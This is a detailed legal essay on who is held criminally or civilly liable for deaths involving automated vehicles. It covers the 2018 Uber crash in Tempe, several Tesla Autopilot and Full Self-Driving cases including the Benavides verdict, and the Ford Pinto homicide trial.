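Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. Uber had fitted the Volvo with its experimental driving software and was paying Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and watch the road. Vasquez eventually pleaded guilty to a crime, but nobody charged Uber or any of the people who built and ran its test programme.

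Prosecutors in the Twin Cities often had little evidence beyond the driver's own account. In Tempe, the car logged what its software detected, a camera filmed Vasquez, and a streaming service recorded what her phone was playing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents for the US government, combined these records in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

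### The last six seconds

The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The car was going 44 mph, just under the speed limit, as it came around a bend. Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead and already crossing the road, well away from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
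| 5.6 | Radar detects her and labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) labels her an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
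| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions on how each type of object usually moves and where the particular object had been. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label would have helped only if it had lasted long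 enough for the software to track her movement, because Uber had not programmed the system to predict that people would cross outside a crosswalk.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber designed the car to respond in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software did nothing for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the human time to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. At the permitted rate, the brakes would have needed about 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. The car was 1.2 seconds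 from Herzberg when the pause began, so removing the pause alone would not have allowed it to reach that force before impact.

The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, reproduced the crash with a real car and a dummy, and the car either stopped before reaching the dummy or slowed a great deal. Uber had solved the compatibility problem by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

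Vasquez had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. She looked down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

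She told them she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later told the court that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while *The Voice*, a television talent show, played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it. Uber's rules banned phone use in either case.

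### From the crash to the plea

*Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reports that Herzberg's family settled their civil claim against Uber shortly after the crash. Her husband and daughter also sued the city, alleging that a brick path across the median invited people to cross there. The city has since removed the path. If the claim against Uber had gone to trial, the company could have pointed out that Herzberg crossed illegally and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Her family could not have used the federal investigators' report, because American law bars it from civil suits for damages.

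The criminal case took more than five years. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the file to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to Maricopa County for further review and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which she thought probably misrepresented what a person in the driver's seat could have seen.

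Polk's letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's management. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". The letter also did not rule out charges against individual managers or engineers. But Maricopa County could take the case back only because Uber was no longer a suspect, and reopening the question of the company's guilt would have revived the conflict of interest.

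A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, due to end in July 2026. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

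### Why the more blameworthy state of mind brought the lighter sentence

On paper, Vasquez admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required. FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-1201. Endangerment; classification* defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Arizona defines recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, so the offender must have been aware of the risk. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, which covers an offender who never noticed the risk.

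Endangerment is still the lesser offence because it does not require anyone to be hurt. If the risk is of imminent death, it is a class 6 felony, the lowest grade of felony in Arizona, and carries up to two years in prison, according to Shouse Law. Negligent homicide is a class 4 felony, with a maximum of three years and nine months for a first offence. Some repeat offenders face more, and Vasquez may have been one of them because she had two earlier felony convictions. If prosecutors had proved that she recklessly caused the death, the crime would have been manslaughter, a class 2 felony.

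Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to an offence that did not include Herzberg's death but required a higher level of fault. Systems that punish results tend to work this way, though English campaigners had wanted the reverse when they asked for charges that named the death. The plea also reflects bargaining, in which lawyers often settle on an outcome first and then find an offence that allows it. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said only that the sentence was appropriate given the "mitigating and aggravating factors". Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. Vasquez risked prison, and prosecutors would have faced a defence that blamed Uber and could draw on federal findings.

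### Could prosecutors have convicted Uber?

Nobody at Uber wanted Herzberg to die or was practically certain that someone would, so only recklessness and criminal negligence are plausible.

For recklessness, prosecutors would have needed to show that someone senior knew of a substantial risk of death and ignored it. Uber knew some of the relevant facts. It trained operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely, but its software did not account for them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, so they probably missed other violations. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two (Fortune,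 2019).

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He recommended putting two people in each car and shrinking the fleet. The Information, a technology news site, published the email in December 2018. It is probably the best evidence of recklessness, because it shows that senior people were told about the problems. But they had only five days to respond, and a manager who knows about frequent minor collisions does not necessarily know that someone is likely to be killed. Uber's crash record would also have helped the defence, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

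Uber also acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA. Underestimating the difficulty is a poor excuse, but it is a reasonable defense to a charge of recklessness, because a company that underestimates a risk has not consciously disregarded its full extent.

Criminal negligence fits the evidence better. The NTSB found that the test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and get worse at it as the machine improves. Uber's cameras could have shown how its operators were coping, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

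A jury would still have had to find that this was a gross deviation from reasonable care, and some facts favoured Uber. The company gave operators three weeks of training and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel. No federal safety standard covered automated driving, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Complying with weak rules is not a defence to homicide, but it makes jurors harder to persuade that a company fell far below the norm in an industry only a few years old.

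Uber's lawyers would also have argued that Vasquez, not the company, caused the death. This argument is weaker than it looks because, under the Model Penal Code, a defendant can be responsible for a result within the risk they should have been aware of, even if someone else's mistake contributed. When a company relies on one person to watch the road, the obvious risk is that the person will stop watching, as Vasquez did.

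The company's size would have been a further obstacle. For most serious offences, the Code requires proof that the board or a senior manager was personally involved in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, the test is how senior management organised the company's activities, which is close to what the NTSB investigated. A prosecution under that test would have had a better chance, but it would still have been difficult. On the evidence now public, a charge of negligent homicide against Uber looks arguable, and Polk's letter does not explain why she thought otherwise.

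### The individual engineers

The legal scholar Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, treats the Tempe case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than the programmers. She argues that a programmer can be criminally responsible for a death, despite the distance in time and space between the programming and the death, provided that the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk and that preventing it was part of their "functional obligations", roughly the job they were there to do.

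These conditions considerably narrow a programmer's liability. Bo thinks a programmer arguably could not foresee an accident that resulted from someone else mislabelling the training data. A pedestrian who unforeseeably slips into the road would break the chain of causation. She also thinks the programmer is not responsible for designing the interface between car and driver, even though a bad interface may be why the driver fails to act.

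Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers was a design decision rather than a flaw in the data. The risk was obvious, and predicting where people will walk is a central part of programming a self-driving car, so an engineer who made that decision could meet Bo's test for causation.

Proving the mental state would be much harder. The engineers knew that the software was unfinished, and they relied on a human to deal with its mistakes. Even the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. The danger came from combining that suppression with the lost tracking history, the disabled Volvo brakes, the single operator and the unwatched camera. An engineer could reasonably accept weaker emergency braking if two alert people were in the car. That decision looks much worse with only one operator and nobody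 checking on her, but the engineer may have had no say in staffing.

Bo's second condition makes this problem worse. It protects programmers from blame for things outside their job, which seems fair, but more than 1,000 people shared the work at Uber's test division. If each is responsible only for their own part, possibly nobody is responsible for how the parts fitted together. Bo acknowledges that the division of labour makes it hard to identify who is responsible. A senior manager was best placed to see the whole, so a prosecutor looking for an individual defendant would have done better to start with that manager than with the programmers.

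### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over the system. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where official accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

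Much of this fits Tempe, where Uber's design left Vasquez to handle every problem the software could not solve. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking partly so that she could act, but it did not alert her for another second. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court that putting her in the car alone made a crash a matter of "when". The evidence was also lopsided, because Uber's equipment had recorded where Vasquez was looking throughout the drive, but no comparable record existed of what her managers were thinking when they removed the second operator.

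The main objection is that watching the road was Vasquez's job. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Police had called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, though its role is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal blame. Elish's idea applies best to people who could not realistically have prevented the accident, but Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her training had covered the software's limitations.

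If the prosecution is right that Vasquez started a television show on her phone before the 39-minute drive, she deserved a conviction. A common defense is that boredom made her distraction predictable, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed it to "automation complacency" after so many uneventful trips. But complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains a decision to start a show, which criminal law has good reason to treat more harshly than a lapse. The predictability of distraction is also a reason to blame Uber for relying on a single operator. Vasquez's guilt does not reduce the company's, and the objection to the outcome in Tempe is that prosecutors pursued only her.

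In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether ordinary people divide blame in the same way. Participants judged hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both did, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

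Niek Beckers and colleagues came closer to Elish's concern in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

The pattern seems to change when the car has no human driver to blame. *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports experiments in which participants considered crashes that were another party's fault. They held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver in the same position, apparently because they could more easily imagine the self-driving car acting to avoid the collision. The experiments used short written scenarios, and jurors who spend weeks hearing evidence may judge differently. Still, the results suggest that a company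 can benefit, in court as well as on the road, from keeping a human behind the wheel.

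## Tesla driver assistance: drivers prosecuted, the company sued

Customers who switch on Tesla's driver assistance systems take on much the same job Rafaela Vasquez had, but without pay or training. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Tesla says both require "fully attentive" drivers. Both are level 2 systems, so the person in the driver's seat is still legally driving. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes believed to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths.

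Prosecutors charged the drivers in fatal crashes in California and Texas with manslaughter. In a civil suit over a third fatal crash, in Florida, a jury there ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. No prosecutor is known to have charged Tesla with a crime over any of the three crashes.

### Gardena, 2019

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was behind the wheel of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when it left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez, 40, and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, 39. Relatives said the two were on their first date, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

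Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. He appears to have been the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash while using a partially automated driving system (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). Because the charges alleged gross negligence, prosecutors did not have to prove that Riad knew he was about to run the light.

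Relying on Autopilot was a weak defense to that charge, because in 2019 Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights and Riad had to see the light and brake. A Tesla engineer testified that no brakes were applied, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. AP's coverage of the hearing added that the brakes had gone unused for six minutes and that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. The six minutes are less significant than they seem, since a driver using Autopilot on a freeway has little reason to brake. Autopilot then checked for attention mainly by sensing force on the wheel, so Riad's hand could have satisfied it even if he wasn't looking at the road.

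Riad pleaded no contest to both counts in June 2023, which let him accept a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. The judge sentenced him to two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a "hospital and morgue program", according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

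The plea ended the case before a jury could decide how much Autopilot mattered. Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that the spouse of one victim blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient. Experts saw the prosecution as a warning to other drivers that they could not leave the driving to such systems.

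### Katy, 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a family home in Katy, a suburb of Houston, and fatally injured Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, had been making deliveries for DoorDash. He told first responders that the car was on "autopilot", and told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 in Full Self-Driving mode. He also recalled changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and said that he had "passed out".

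Police gave a different account in an affidavit, according to the Houston television station KPRC (2026). Video shows Butler finishing what was probably his last delivery at about 8:02 p.m., walking normally and apparently alert. The crash happened about a minute later. During that minute, the car slowed almost to a stop under FSD, and Butler pressed the accelerator, which overrides the software's choice of speed. He rolled through a stop sign, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

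The software then signalled left for the next turn and began to steer into it. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the steering wheel turned right as someone pressed the accelerator again, and the car carried on towards the end of the street. Within six seconds the pedal was at 100 percent. The car reached 73 mph, hit the kerb, left the ground and went into the house. Investigators found no sign that Butler had touched the brake pedal in the last minute, and no stuck accelerator, trapped floor mat or mechanical fault.

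Data recovered from the car confirmed that the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The report is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

#### Recklessness in Texas

Manslaughter in Texas means recklessly causing someone's death, and it is a second-degree felony with a sentence of two to 20 years. The state defines recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, so prosecutors must show that Butler knew he was putting someone's life at risk. If he should have noticed the risk but did not, prosecutors could prove at most criminally negligent homicide, which carries up to two years.

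The affidavit alleges that Butler was reckless because he accelerated to an excessive speed, failed to brake and left the road. Anyone who knowingly drives at 73 mph towards a house is reckless, so the case depends on whether he knew what he was doing. Prosecutors rely partly on Google searches he made in the weeks before, including "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches help explain why an impatient driver would hurry the car past a stop sign. They are much weaker evidence that he meant to hold the pedal down on a short residential street, where he had nothing to gain by doing so.

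The electric car site Electrek suggests another explanation in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. Many FSD users rest a foot on the accelerator to move the car along at empty junctions, and Butler may have panicked and stamped on the wrong pedal. A driver who thinks he is braking does not know he is speeding up, so at that moment he is not reckless. Prosecutors could argue that he was reckless earlier, when he overrode the software at the stop sign. But rolling through a quiet junction does not usually carry a substantial risk of killing someone indoors further down the street.

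#### Whether there was a voluntary act

Butler's statement that he passed out raises the question of whether he acted voluntarily, which comes before the question of recklessness. Texas, like most places, punishes people only for conduct that includes a voluntary act. Under the Model Penal Code, movements during unconsciousness are not voluntary. If Butler fainted and his foot pushed the pedal down, the law would not treat the acceleration as his act, and his state of mind would not matter.

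A driver who loses consciousness can still be guilty for having decided to drive. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a man who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, drove anyway and killed four children during one. Civil courts can apply similar reasoning to employers. A Georgia appeals court upheld an $8.5 million verdict against a trucking company whose driver had a history of failing to manage his diabetes and caused a crash during a medical emergency, according to Law360's *Ga. Panel Upholds $8.5M Verdict Over Diabetic Driver Crash*. Butler told investigators that he had no history of seizures and had not felt ill that day. Those answers make a blackout less likely, but if he had one, they make it harder to blame him for driving.

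The evidence for a blackout is weak. Hospital tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs, though a simple faint may not show up on tests. If Butler turned the steering wheel, he was probably awake, but if the software turned it after the car had gained too much speed for the corner, the movement isn't evidence either way. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, as writing that the accelerator was still pressed after the impact. That could fit an unconscious driver, but also one who still believed his foot was on the brake.

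Prosecutors charged Butler on 1 July. In mid-July he was still in jail on a $150,000 bond, with his next hearing set for 10 August, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The charge is unproven, and the affidavit contains only the investigators' account. Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued both Butler and Tesla for more than $1 million, alleging that he drove negligently and that Tesla's systems were defective.

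### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case began with a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

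McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, and the claims against Tesla went to trial in a federal court in Miami. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The law firm WSHB calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to court filings reported by Fortune (2025).

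The jury valued the losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owes 33 percent of that, or about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which is more than four-fifths of the total Tesla owes.

#### Florida's test for punitive damages

Florida allows punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means that the defendant knew the conduct was wrongful and highly likely to injure someone, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to a conscious disregard for, or indifference to, the safety of the people exposed to it. In a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business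 legal group, points out that Florida's Supreme Court has compared the required level of negligence to the level required for criminal manslaughter.

The Miami jury thus applied a standard borrowed from homicide law, though with a lower burden of proof and no power to convict. No American jury has come closer to finding Tesla's conduct over Autopilot bad enough to be criminal, but the verdict still falls short of that. The families sued under strict liability, which does not require fault, and the Foundation notes that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. Nobody outside the jury knows which conduct the $200 million was meant to punish.

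#### Tesla's defence

Tesla blamed McGee. He admitted he had been speeding, looking down and reaching for his phone, and the company had repeatedly warned drivers that Autopilot did not replace their attention. Tesla also said his foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's speed control. It made the same point about Butler in June 2026.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected McGee's inattention. They said the company's marketing gave drivers false confidence and its monitoring did too little to make them watch the road. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) treats the verdict as a warning that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver.

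The Washington Legal Foundation argues that punitive damages should be unavailable even if Tesla is liable. It says that Autopilot met industry standards, that a third party, McGee, was mainly to blame, and that Tesla had studied how drivers used the system and improved its warnings. But that research could also count against Tesla, because it means the company knew drivers were inattentive. Whether it does depends on how much Tesla did in response. McGee's larger share of the blame is a weak objection because punitive damages concern Tesla's own conduct, and an inattentive driver is no more an outside cause here than Vasquez was in Tempe.

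Tesla has a better argument from precedent. Jeremy Banner also died in Florida in 2019, in a Model 3 on Autopilot. EVMagz reported that a state appeals court barred his estate from seeking punitive damages and described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and compliant with all industry and regulatory standards. Federal courts hearing claims under Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts unless they have good reason to think that its Supreme Court would disagree. Banner was the driver, while Benavides was a bystander who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot or seen its warnings. But if Tesla's conduct in selling Autopilot was not bad enough to justify punitive damages when the victim was the driver, it is hard to see why it should be when the victim was a bystander.

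#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of those states filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the case as pending, and no later ruling is known.

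Even if Tesla loses on liability, the appeal could save it well over $100 million. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio in this case. Tesla has also asked for the total value placed on the losses to be cut from $129 million to at most $69 million, according to Newsio (2025).

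| Outcome | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict as upheld in February 2026 | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Losses valued at $69m, punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $22.8m | $68.3m | $91.1m |
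| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |

The cap lowers the award only if it is based on Tesla's share of the $129 million. Three times the full amount would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

### Different courts for the driver and the company

Riad was convicted and ordered to pay $23,000, while Tesla was held liable for $243 million but not convicted of a crime. This is partly because a prosecutor can identify the driver within minutes and needs to explain only one person's conduct, while a family seeking compensation has a strong reason to sue the defendant with more money. The law also contributes, because the family can win under strict liability without proving the state of mind of anyone at Tesla.

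Civil and criminal cases also treat shared blame differently. The Florida jury had to divide responsibility into percentages that added up to 100, so any share it assigned to Tesla reduced McGee's. Criminal courts do not divide guilt this way. If Riad was grossly negligent, he was guilty of vehicular manslaughter however badly Tesla had behaved, although a judge could consider Tesla's role at sentencing.

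Most civil claims also end without a public finding about Tesla. Before the Benavides trial, courts had dismissed many similar cases and Tesla had settled others. It settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A later Electrek article argues that the size of the Benavides verdict matters less than the fact that jurors saw internal evidence and compared Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot could do. Florida legislators considered a bill this year to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March.

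### Misleading names and weak monitoring

The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" suggest that the car needs less help from the driver than it does. California's vehicle regulator accused Tesla of misleading buyers with them, and an administrative judge agreed in December 2025. Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales in the state after it changed its marketing.

A misleading name can lessen a driver's criminal fault if the driver believed it. Someone who sincerely thinks the car will stop at a red light is not consciously disregarding the risk of running it. In Texas, that belief would defeat a manslaughter charge based on running the light if the jury accepted that the driver held it. In California, where Riad's charge required only gross negligence, the belief would help much less unless a reasonable person could have shared it. Tesla's warnings make that difficult to argue. Clearer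 warnings to pay attention strengthen the company's defence in a civil case, but they also make it easier for a prosecutor to show that a driver who looked away should have known better.

The driver would also need evidence that they saw the marketing and relied on it. Tesla is making a similar argument in a class action over its self-driving claims, where it argues there is no evidence that all the buyers saw the alleged misstatement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

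McGee has the best claim of the three drivers to have been misled. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. But he knew that he had taken his eyes off the road at 62 mph and that he was supposed to be watching it. His trust in Autopilot makes him less blameworthy than a driver who expected no help from the car, but he was still careless. Butler, by contrast, complained in his searches that FSD was too timid, so its name had not lulled him into trusting it with everything. Electrek's criticism of Tesla in his case is mostly that FSD's design encourages drivers to keep a foot over the accelerator, because it continues to steer while they control the speed.

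Weak monitoring adds to the company's fault but reduces the driver's only slightly. Drivers who look down at a phone do not need a sensor to know they have looked away. An alert could still have made them look up, and Tesla could have provided one. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system that was supposed to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. Drivers who spend months looking away without an alert or an accident may also come to think that it is safe. That is a reason for a lighter sentence, but it weighs more heavily against Tesla, because the company can see a pattern across its whole fleet and each driver knows only their own habits.

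### Vehicle data and the driver's state of mind

Within a few days, a record of Butler's speed, steering and pedal use contradicted his account. Without that record, prosecutors would have had a sober driver with no memory of the crash and a car whose software might have failed. They might well have declined the case, as Minneapolis prosecutors did after Charles Lord's death, when they could not rule out a steering fault.

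The data show that the software did not set the car's speed of 73 mph, but not whether the driver wanted to go faster or thought he was braking. Either way, the record would show the accelerator pressed to the floor. Investigators often have to look elsewhere for evidence of intention, such as the searches on Butler's phone. A camera facing the driver could also help, as it did in Tempe, but the footage KPRC describes came from a dash camera and exterior cameras.

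A log can also make a driver look guiltier than a human witness would. Jurors who see "100 percent" beside an accelerator reading may take it as proof that the driver chose to accelerate, although a panicking driver can mistake the accelerator for the brake and hold it to the floor for several seconds. The defence would need an expert to explain this, and few delivery drivers can easily afford one.

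Tesla has an advantage over both drivers and victims because its cars can send crash data to its servers. Four days after the crash, and more than three weeks before the NTSB published its findings, Tesla announced that Butler had overridden FSD. Its statement was accurate on that point. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which their own expert later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to AP. Butler and Tesla are now defendants in the same civil suit, where each benefits if the jury blames the other, so his lawyers have good reason to have their own expert read the car's data.

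## Manufacturers in American criminal courts: the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX

American prosecutors rarely charge a manufacturer over deaths involving its products, and neither of the two cases described here ended in a conviction. The best-known attempt began in 1978, when an Indiana grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a burning Pinto. In 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the Justice Department charged the company only with defrauding a regulator.

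### The Pinto trial

On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway near Goshen, Indiana, and the Pinto burst into flames. The crash killed Judy Ulrich, 18, her sister Lynn Marie, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. The van's driver had looked down to reach for a dropped cigarette, according to Becker, Jipson and Bruce in *The Pinto Legacy*, much as George McGee reached for his phone in Key Largo. The local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, still prosecuted Ford. A 1977 Indiana law on charging corporations made this possible, according to WRTV's *1980*.

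Ford risked a fine of only $30,000, but a conviction would have helped people suing the company over Pinto fires. Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence, while the prosecutor, Cosentino, had a budget of $20,000.

The indictment accused Ford of recklessly designing and building the car. But the US Constitution forbids punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards, and Ford had built this Pinto years before the law changed. The judge, Harold Staffeldt, therefore limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had carried out its recall too slowly in the 41 days before the crash, as *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains. Those days apparently ran from 1 July, when the current version of the homicide statute took effect. Ford had already agreed in June to recall the car, so Cosentino had to prove that Ford was consciously disregarding the danger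 even during the recall.

Evidence about the original design could still have shown what Ford knew by 1978, but the jury saw only some of it. Staffeldt excluded Ford's crash tests of earlier Pintos because their design differed from the 1973 model's. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*, Staffeldt also refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial, after saying in open court that he had probably admitted too much already and that a conviction might not survive an appeal.

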